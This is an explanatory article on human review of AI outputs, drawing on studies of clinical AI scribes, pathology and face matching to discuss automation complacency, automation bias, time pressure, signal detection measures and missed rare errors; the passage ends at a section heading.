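# Giving human reviewers enough time to evaluate AI outputs critically

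## What is a critical review of an AI output, and what makes one superficial?

In human review of AI outputs, a person looks at what an AI system has produced and accepts, corrects or rejects it, usually before it takes effect. For example, doctors sign clinical notes that software drafted from a recording of the consultation, programmers approve code that a model wrote, and insurance staff confirm or overturn a decision that an algorithm proposed. Organisations rely on human review because AI systems make mistakes and somebody has to answer for the result. Whether it catches mistakes depends on what the reviewer does before approving the output. A review is critical if the reviewer tests the output against evidence independent of it and could have rejected it. Approving an output without such a test makes the review superficial, even if it is fully documented.

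### One sentence in a patient's record

A small example comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study in which clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. One AI summary contained a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". A clinician who went back to the full record found that the dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, had gone up because the patient tolerated 500 mg well, and that nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c, the blood test for average glucose over the past few months. The summary correctly reported the increase but gave the wrong reason for it, and a doctor who believes the diabetes is getting worse might raise the dose again or add a second drug.

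Suppose this summary reaches a doctor who has to decide on the next prescription. A critical review would take her through six steps:

1. Understand the question. For a prescription she needs the drug, the dose, the reason for the last change and the latest test result. Last year's sprained ankle can wait.
2. Form an expectation. Doctors usually start metformin low and raise it as the patient's stomach allows, so an early increase needs no bad news behind it. An increase for worsening control should have a recent high HbA1c next to it.
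3. Find the claims that matter. Here it is the half-sentence about worsening control.
4. Check them against a source. She opens the full record and looks for the test result.
5. Decide. She accepts the summary, corrects the sentence or throws the draft out.
6. Record what she checked and what she changed.

Forming an expectation before reading an output takes seconds and can help a reviewer a good deal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes (programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation) documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by phone can catch this error without opening any other record, whereas one who starts from the draft may accept the examination section because it looks tidy.

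Small details in a clinical note can matter in a review. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised names, medication dosages and test details, which can change the clinical meaning. *One note in three* (2026), a companion census to the work on judges, found a similar pattern after testing the three scribes on the same 142 consultations. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes, and missing or wrong allergy and medication information was the largest group. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the work is a preprint and Fox works at a vendor, Composo.

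Reviewers can find some errors only by checking the source. In one consultation in the census, the patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, but the note recorded a definite 7.0%. Both values are believable, so even a careful reading of the note would not expose the error. Another note attributed the grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother. This contradicted the note's own history section, so an attentive reader could have found the error without checking the source.

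Checking each claim in a draft does not reveal what the draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation tools, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise something absent. To find them, the reviewer can also list what the record establishes and look for each item in the draft. Fox and colleagues found that this second check helped LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's text. Given pairs of notes, one intact and one flawed, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. An open question about what is missing gives a judge no text to point to. Judges did better with a list of facts to check, though they still missed most omissions. The experiment did not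 test whether such a list helps people as much.

### What a hurried reviewer leaves out

If the same doctor has forty summaries to clear before lunch, she will still read each one, more or less, and sign it, because the software releases nothing without a signature. But she will probably no longer form an expectation or check the full record, which is the step that takes the most time. She will then be judging only whether the text is plausible, and language models produce very plausible text, so she will approve the metformin sentence.

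Her signature looks the same on both days because the system stores her name, the time and the word "approved" whether or not she opened the record. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which sets out a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, makes the general point that a logged human acceptance does not on its own establish that the accepted item is correct.

An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found an example of superficial review. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who used the drafts to write discharge notes, five removed the invented procedures, and the least experienced left them in. One draft and six physicians are too few to show much about the effect of experience. But a later reader could not have distinguished the uncorrected note from one written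 by a doctor who had checked the draft. A fuller entry, such as "reason for dose change checked against the March visit", would separate the two kinds of review, at least until reviewers began filling it in out of habit.

### Complacency and bias

Psychologists who study automation use two terms for how review becomes superficial, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for this tendency, finds three elements in most definitions: a person is responsible for monitoring the system, monitors it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Automation bias affects decisions, because the person relies on the system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of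 hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who describe this as using the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

A doctor who opens no records because the last four hundred summaries were fine is complacent. If she does stop at a sentence about metformin, half remembers that a blood test was still outstanding, and trusts the summary anyway, she is showing automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) bases its definition of automation bias on this second case, in which people discount contradictory information. It cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, complacent clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been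 generally reliable, several tasks compete for their attention and the shift is nearly over, while automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine declares a case normal.

A resulting mistake is called a commission error when the person follows an incorrect output, and an omission error when the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. ("Omission" can also mean a fact that the AI left out of its text.) Prescribing software with safety alerts produces both errors. A doctor who changes a sound prescription because of a false alert makes a commission error, and one who lets a dangerous prescription through because no alert appeared makes an omission error. People overlook some problems anyway, so an experiment needs a comparison group working without the software to show that missing alerts cause people to overlook problems. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*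 included such a group. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no software support.

Researchers do not agree on how the two errors map onto the two tendencies. Mosier's definition puts both errors under automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), regard the two tendencies as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both. They also conclude that both tendencies affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. In practice, someone running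 a review process cannot tell from a missed error alone whether the reviewer failed to look or looked and deferred.

### Measuring a reviewer

The simplest measure is the detection rate, the share of errors in AI outputs that reviewers catch. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that they wrongly flag, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every output. If 20 of 200 summaries contain an error, and a doctor flags 15 of those 20 along with 9 of the 180 sound ones, her detection rate is 75% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. If she then flags more of both, she has become more suspicious, but not necessarily better at telling them apart. Fox and colleagues faced this problem with their machine reviewers. One method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and another caught 24.6% with a rate of 2.7%. Which one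 a clinic should prefer depends on how much harm a missed fact does compared with a wasted check.

Calculating a detection rate also requires knowing where the errors are, which is hard to establish. The emergency department audit counted six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but when doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same items, so it is unclear whether leaving them out was an error. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as answer keys and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by seeding errors, which means placing known errors among real items.

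Two further measures capture the AI's influence on a person's judgement, and both require the person to give an opinion before seeing the output. A negative consultation occurs when incorrect AI advice overturns a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25%, the threshold for a form of DNA sequencing. About 7% of the AI-assisted estimates were negative consultations. That percentage is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among experts who were correct at first and then received incorrect advice. However, a few estimates near 25% would probably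 have crossed the threshold on a second look even without the AI.

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an image has 32% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 20%, and the pathologist settles on 24%. The weight of advice is (24 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.6. This is also a negative consultation, because the final estimate is below 25%. If the pathologist had settled on 26%, the weight would have been 0.4 and the judgement would have stayed on the correct side of 25%.

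A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Negative values mean that they moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean that they moved past it. The formula gives no value when the advice equals the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across research on advice and about 0.54 for general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. A weight of 0.5 would generally be rational when the advice is honest and independent of the person's own estimate. In their own analysis, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't show the direction of movement. If the pathologist had reacted against the AI and gone from 30% up to 35%, the variant would give 0.25, the same value as if the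 estimate had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's prediction.

### Why agreement and minutes mislead

Organisations have logs of how often reviewers agreed with the AI and how long each item was open. They rarely have records of what reviewers thought before seeing the AI's output, or of whether they caught errors planted to test them.

A reviewer's agreement rate is a poor guide to whether their reviews are critical, because a reviewer should agree often with an AI that is usually right. If an AI is correct in 95 of 100 cases, one reviewer might reject only the five wrong outputs, while another approves those five and rejects five correct ones. Both agree with the AI 95% of the time, but the first detects every error and the second detects none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance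 as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance, its third term, requires distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. An agreement rate cannot separate these kinds of reliance without a record of when the AI was wrong.

Review time can mislead in a different way. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Some of that time surely went to scrutiny, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* also describes edits such as turning paragraphs into bullet lists and moving text under other headings, which can take several minutes without testing a single claim. A reviewer may also leave an item open while answering the phone. Short times are therefore more informative than long ones. If finding the metformin entry in the full record takes a minute, an approval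 after eight seconds cannot have included that check, while an approval after five minutes may or may not have.

### Speed and accuracy

The speed-accuracy trade-off underlies all this. People's judgements tend to become less accurate as they make them faster. A common explanation is that people gradually collect evidence and stop once they have enough to commit to a judgement. Under time pressure, meaning less time than they would choose to take, they commit on less evidence, so chance or a first impression decides more of the cases. Accuracy typically rises steeply with the first additional moments and then levels off, until more time adds almost nothing. Reviewing an AI output departs from this pattern in two ways. First, a source check helps only once it is finished, so a reviewer with half the time needed to find a test result gains nothing from starting to look. Second, reviewers who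 run out of time seldom guess at random, and tend to approve the output because that is easier. If an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 95% of the time but has a detection rate of zero. Average accuracy can therefore look healthy under severe time pressure, even though the reviewer misses all five of the errors the organisation employed them to catch.

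## What does time pressure do to a reviewer's judgement?

Time pressure can make a review superficial in two ways. First, it can weaken the reviewer's own judgement. A doctor who has only skimmed the metformin case will not have much of an opinion on why the dose went up, so she has little reason to object when the summary attributes the increase to worsening diabetes. Second, it can keep a reviewer from checking her suspicions. A doctor who suspects that the blood test is still outstanding may sign anyway because she has no time to look for the result.

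Weak judgement and missing checks need different remedies. A reviewer with no firm opinion needs time with the case itself, preferably before the AI's answer appears. If the reviewer is skipping checks, they need more time after the answer appears and quick access to the source. Experiments have usually limited only one of these kinds of time, which probably explains much of the disagreement between their results.

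### Hurried judgement without AI

The speed-accuracy trade-off also appears when no AI is involved. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes it as a consistent finding in visual search, where people look for a target in an image, whether experimenters ask them to be quick or set a time limit.

Very short time limits can make people less accurate at face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite an experiment in which people were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time after 2 seconds or with no limit. But in another experiment, both professional facial examiners and novices did worse with 2 seconds than with 30. Without a limit, people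 usually answer within 5 to 6 seconds, so a 10-second limit puts little pressure on them in this task.

### Ten seconds per image

In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure. The 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells first alone and two weeks later with AI. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. In each round they judged ten images at their own pace and ten against a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the others.

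In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper on the same experts, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain that they set the countdown to ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot run averaged ten seconds per image. After three quarters of that time, the software blurred the image and the AI's prediction. The experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so it restricted their viewing time more than their answering time.

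In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts working alone missed the true value by an average of 13.55 percentage points without a countdown and 15.29 with one. With AI, the average errors were 11.74 and 12.23, a smaller difference that may be due to chance. The difference without AI only just passes a one-sided significance test, and the study found no significant effect of time pressure when all four conditions were analysed together. The AI may have offset some of the accuracy the experts lost by hurrying. The experts hardly noticed any loss. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in the AI-assisted estimates was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

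The AI moved the experts across the 25% threshold that defined a correct answer in only 67 of 560 assisted estimates. In 29 of these it corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 it led the expert from a correct answer to a wrong one, a "negative consultation". Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more frequent in this sample. With so few cases, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation that treats every estimate as independent can't rule out a true increase of about four percentage points, which would raise the rate by more than half.

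When negative consultations occurred under the countdown, the final estimates were off by 27.79 percentage points on average, compared with 19.42 without time pressure. That 8.4-point gap is much larger than the one or two points by which hurrying reduced accuracy overall. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they had too few cases to test this properly and only describe the difference. The errors also varied widely within each group of 19. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for the gap, so it may well be due to chance too.

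The evidence on reliance is firmer. The average weight of advice, in the variant that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. In a regression predicting each final estimate from the expert's own first estimate and the AI's prediction, the coefficient on the expert's estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50 under the countdown, while the coefficient on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that reliance was higher still in the negative consultations, where it rose from 0.58 to 0.65.

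Each step up in professional experience (for example from 5–10 years to 10–15) went with a decrease about as large as the 0.06 increase. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in the AI-assisted round relied on it more.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether hurried experts checked the AI less or simply had weaker opinions of their own. The measure counts any change in an estimate between the two rounds, and hurried estimates are likely to be less repeatable. An expert who says 30% after a quick look might say 38% two weeks later without any help. If the AI predicts 45%, the measure counts that change as reliance. Some of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 may therefore reflect noisier judgement, but nobody estimated the images twice without AI, so it is unknown how much.

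### When the AI makes the same mistake

A reviewer is especially unlikely to catch an error she would have made herself. Rosbach and colleagues call it false confirmation when an expert and the AI are wrong in the same direction. They found that experts whose first estimate was wrong gave the AI's prediction more weight when it confirmed their error. The prediction's coefficient was 0.60 when it was within 15 percentage points of the expert's estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was further away.

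The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry often fall back on what they already believe. They measured how much of the initial gap between the expert's estimate and the AI's remained in the expert's final estimate. The coefficient fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one, which they interpret as weaker confirmation bias. They suggest that hurried experts follow the AI more, whether or not it agrees with them.

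The figures fit that suggestion, but they are weak evidence that agreement matters less under time pressure, because a general increase in reliance would lower the coefficient by itself. If an expert always moved 44% of the way towards the AI instead of 35%, the remaining distance would fall from 65% to 56% of the original. A better test would compare nearby and distant predictions separately with and without the countdown, but the paper makes that comparison only for both time conditions combined.

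### Faces that disappear after two seconds

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues comes closer to isolating weak judgement. They showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 adults recruited online, each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. They could take as long as they liked over both answers, but they could not look at the photographs again to check the system's answer. The instructions correctly gave the system's accuracy as 92.3%.

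The published averages imply that people working alone were right on 62.8% of pairs after 2 seconds, 65.5% after 5 and 67.6% after 10. After seeing the system's answer, they reached 77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8%. The system helped most when people had seen the faces for the shortest time, and it roughly halved the gap between the 2-second and 10-second conditions.

Participants also changed their answers more often when they had less time, on 17.7% of pairs in the 2-second condition and 14.8% in the 10-second condition. They did not necessarily trust the system more, because people who make more mistakes disagree with an accurate system more often and so have more chances to change their answers. If participants' errors were independent of the system's, the two would have disagreed on about 39% of pairs in the 2-second condition and 35% in the 10-second condition, and participants would have switched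 to the system's answer in roughly 45% and 42% of those disagreements. On this rough estimate, more than half of the extra changes came from the additional disagreements, and the rest came from participants being slightly more willing to switch.

Confidence had a far larger effect. When participants had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had been definite, both figures were 6.7%. All four percentages include pairs on which participants already agreed with the system and so had no answer to switch. An unsure person can benefit a lot from good advice, but also has trouble noticing when the advice is bad.

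Hua and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would accept more of the system's mistakes, but they did not find a significant increase. On pairs the system got wrong, its answers lowered participants' accuracy relative to their own first answers by 44.4% in the 2-second condition, 45.3% in the 5-second condition and 31.1% in the 10-second condition. This pattern roughly matches their prediction, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

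The system made only two errors in each condition, so a single lucky guess moved a participant's score by 50 percentage points. The 129 participants gave 258 answers on these errors per condition, but all the answers came from the same six pairs of faces. Making the system wrong more often may change how people treat it, and including twenty errors per condition while keeping accuracy at 92.3% would have required about 260 pairs in each. With so few errors, the result leaves open whether time pressure makes people accept more of them.

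Participants would have been 92.3% accurate if they had accepted every answer the system gave, though they would have caught none of its errors. Their actual accuracy stayed below 80% even after 10 seconds. In a block of 26 pairs, the average participant in the 2-second condition gave almost six wrong final answers. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so at least three or four of those answers must have contradicted a correct one. People in this experiment were poor at distinguishing good advice from bad, with or without time pressure.

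### Looking things up against the clock

Many reviewers cannot find an error by studying the output more closely, because the evidence is elsewhere. Research on clinicians who look up answers in the medical literature is relevant, although it concerns using a search engine, not reviewing AI outputs. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 people 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy. Most participants were final-year medical students, and some were doctors and nurses. They first answered from their own knowledge, then had 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question to search a collection of more than 700,000 articles before answering again.

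The search raised participants' correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7% when they said afterwards that they had had more than enough time, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% when they said they had not had enough. They were also more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one when they reported having too little time. An unfinished search can evidently be worse than no search, for instance if the reader finds an article that supports a wrong answer and has no time to read another.

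These percentages are grouped by how much pressure people felt, not by the time limits the researchers assigned. That feeling may be partly a result of the failed search. Someone given nine minutes who finds nothing may well say the time was too short, while someone given three who finds the right article in two will say it was plenty. Hard questions would also produce both wrong answers and a feeling of pressure. The fall from 65% to 41% therefore probably overstates the effect of the time limit. Comparing results across the assigned limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes would have given better evidence of cause.

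People can check less without any visible loss of accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey studied a simulated medical search task. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, participants searched the images less when they were short of time and had an automated aid, but the aid was highly reliable and offset the harm time pressure did to their performance.

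### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on an automated aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice and colleagues found that people doing a simulated drone task depended more on a target-detection aid when under time pressure. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found no benefit from time pressure in luggage screening, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure.

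Some of this disagreement disappears when we separate reliance from accuracy. Relying more on an aid raises accuracy if the aid is reliable and lowers it otherwise, so Rice's two results can come from the same behaviour. But the aid's reliability cannot explain why people sometimes rely on it less when they have less time.

One possible reason is the order in which people form their own judgement and see the AI's. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) treats reliance on AI as a case of anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust too little. Adjusting takes time and effort, so stopping early can be a reasonable trade-off between time and accuracy. Participants in the paper's experiments saw an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), those with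 more time moved further away from wrong predictions.

Cao and colleagues (2023) used the opposite order, as Mastrianni and colleagues explain. Their participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more willing to accept it. Time pressure had opposite effects on reliance on AI in the two studies, but both results make sense if it keeps people close to whichever answer came first, which was the AI's for Rastogi's participants and their own for Cao's.

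Order doesn't explain everything, however, because Hua's participants also answered before they saw the system's answer, yet they changed their minds more often after a short look. The kind of time limit probably explains the difference. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could see the faces, which weakened their first answers, and then let them reconsider for as long as they wanted. Cao's participants had less time for the decision itself, and so less opportunity to reconsider. If this is right, a viewing limit should increase reliance on advice that comes second, while a response deadline should reduce it. The pathology experiment fits too, because the AI in effect came first. Its prediction was on the screen from the start of the second round, and the expert's own estimate was two weeks old.

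In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing medication. They report that when people received AI advice after making their own decision, time pressure marginally increased their over-reliance on it. They add that this probably depended on how much pressure people felt at each stage of the decision. Testing this would require limiting the time before and after the advice separately, with the same task and the same AI.

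Experiments have not settled whether a reviewer in a hurry should see the AI's recommendation early or late. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants were faster and about as accurate when the recommendation came first, though it may have saved time because people thought less about the case. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid reduced the harm of time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. In a study by Mastrianni and colleagues, 35 medical providers worked through 12 simulated emergencies and received recommendations late, after the patient information. They made more correct decisions than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and took no longer. All of them worked under a time limit, so the experiment did not test the limit's effect.

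Task difficulty also matters. Before their main experiment, Hua and colleagues ran one with an easier face-matching test. The results pointed in the same direction but were not significant, probably because people did so well alone that the system had little to add. A difficult task and a short look have much the same effect, since both leave people unsure of their own answer. Difficulty can therefore explain why time pressure has a large effect in one experiment and a small effect in another, but it explains less well why the effect changes direction between Rastogi's participants and Cao's.

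The time and effort needed to check a claim is probably the most important difference for reviewing AI-written text, and the one these experiments tested least. To verify an estimate of tumour cells, a pathologist looks again at the image, which is already on the screen. Hua's participants could not verify anything once the faces had gone. The doctor with the metformin summary can verify the claim, but only by looking it up in the full record. A slightly shorter time limit might make the pathologist's second look a little less careful, but it could stop the doctor from checking at all. Experiments that put all the evidence on one screen may therefore underestimate how much time pressure affects reviews that require looking up a source.

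These studies may also underestimate the effect of time pressure because of how they imposed it. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally have a certain number of specimens to get through, rather than a countdown for each image. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a limit on the whole session did more harm than a limit on each item. A countdown gives every item the same few seconds, whereas a reviewer with an hour for forty summaries has to divide the time herself, and every minute she spends in one patient's record leaves less for the others.

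## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Reviews can also become superficial when nobody is in a hurry. Checking a reliable system is unrewarding because reviewers almost never find anything wrong. A doctor who looks up the source of every claim in her first fifty AI summaries, and finds every claim correct, has evidence that the software is reliable. She will probably look up fewer sources in the next fifty. Researchers disagree about whether this is carelessness or good sense, but they have a fairly clear idea of when it happens.

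### Flying with an automatic monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

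For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, was constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between a low and a high level every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the routine's failures. The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives average detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with varying reliability.

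When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, so the low detection rate came from having to steer and manage fuel at the same time.

The group with constant reliability included people whose routine was always poor, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. A system whose reliability never changes may give people little reason to check it again, even if it often fails. Participants whose routine got better or worse every ten minutes had a reason to keep checking.

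Unlike someone watching gauges, a doctor reading summaries has the text on the screen until she has finished with it. But she also has other work, such as the next patient, a ringing phone and the rest of the summaries. The flight experiment suggests that a trial of an AI tool will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch on a normal day if they have nothing else to do during the trial, or if the trial is short. The decline in checking took 20 minutes in a simulator, but it may take days or weeks in a clinic.

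### Attention and habit

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend to the ones that seem to need it, and an automated task seldom does. Habit strengthens this tendency, because each time a person skips a check and nothing bad follows, skipping the next one becomes easier. Reviewers of AI outputs are especially prone to this because the consequences of a missed error often appear much later and to someone else. The doctor who signs off on the wrong reason for a metformin increase, for example, may never learn of the mistake.

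Attention can also fail after a person has looked. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. So a log of which instruments a pilot looked at, or which records a doctor opened, would not fully establish that the person took in the information.

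The pilots' experience did not protect them, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's general conclusion about experts. The review's evidence on training is a little more encouraging. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, participants used an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the readings behind its diagnoses than those who had only been told it could fail. Even so, some of those who had seen it fail still followed a wrong diagnosis.

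### Long watches and rare targets

Two related effects help explain why even people who keep looking miss errors. One is that vigilance declines over a long watch. Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators overlooked submarines, published the classic experiment in 1948. He had people watch a clock hand that moved one step every second, except for 12 double jumps in each half-hour. They noticed about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second, after which performance changed little.

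Mackworth's double jumps were so brief that a short lapse of attention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experts in screening programmes examine images that stay in view until they decide to move on. Most AI outputs also stay in view, so a lapse matters less, but reviewers still have to decide when they have looked for long enough.

How rare a target is affects how long people keep looking for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one. When only 1% of the displays did, they missed 30% and gave up sooner on displays where they found nothing.

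Radiologists seem to behave in the same way at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. In that setting, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists then read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because radiologists in a test session also know that someone is studying them. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. According to the article, people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling them that the search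 is important does not help much.

Particular kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) analysed millions of searches from a game where players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Errors in AI outputs probably vary as much in frequency. A doctor who often sees wrong dosages in her summaries will keep looking for them, but she may miss a correct dose change with a wrong reason attached if that comes up only twice a year.

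### Less able or less willing?

A person who misses more targets may have become worse at recognising them, or may simply need more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities with two numbers, which researchers calculate from the detection rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the person is to say a target is there.

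Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of flawed summaries and 16% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is about 2 and her criterion is 0. Some months later she flags 50% of the flawed summaries and 2.3% of the sound ones. Her sensitivity is still 2, but her criterion has risen to 1. She can recognise errors as well as before, but she now lets half of the flawed summaries through because she needs to be more certain before she flags one.

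Rarity mostly has this second effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were present about half the time and searches where they were rare. On average, rarity raised people's criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and did not reliably change their sensitivity. Neither professional experience nor a time limit on each search made a significant difference, but the evidence on time limits is weak because experiments with short limits also tended to use simpler displays.

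The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after each search whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback, which mostly confirms that nothing was there, keeps reminding people how rare targets are. They conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback is slow or absent. Most reviewers of AI outputs work in such places, although a reviewer who checks the source gets feedback each time, and usually learns that the AI was right.

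Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most of the misses of rare targets to these lapses. A reviewer whose mind has wandered is not weighing the evidence at all, so her misses do not come from a strict criterion. Both explanations can be true of the same reviewer, but they have different implications. Slowing down might help someone who gives up too early, while someone whose mind has wandered can spend the extra time thinking about something else. Experiments on slowing people down have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an attempt in which forcing slower responses did not raise the detection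 of rare targets, whereas Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

### Why a more accurate AI is harder to review

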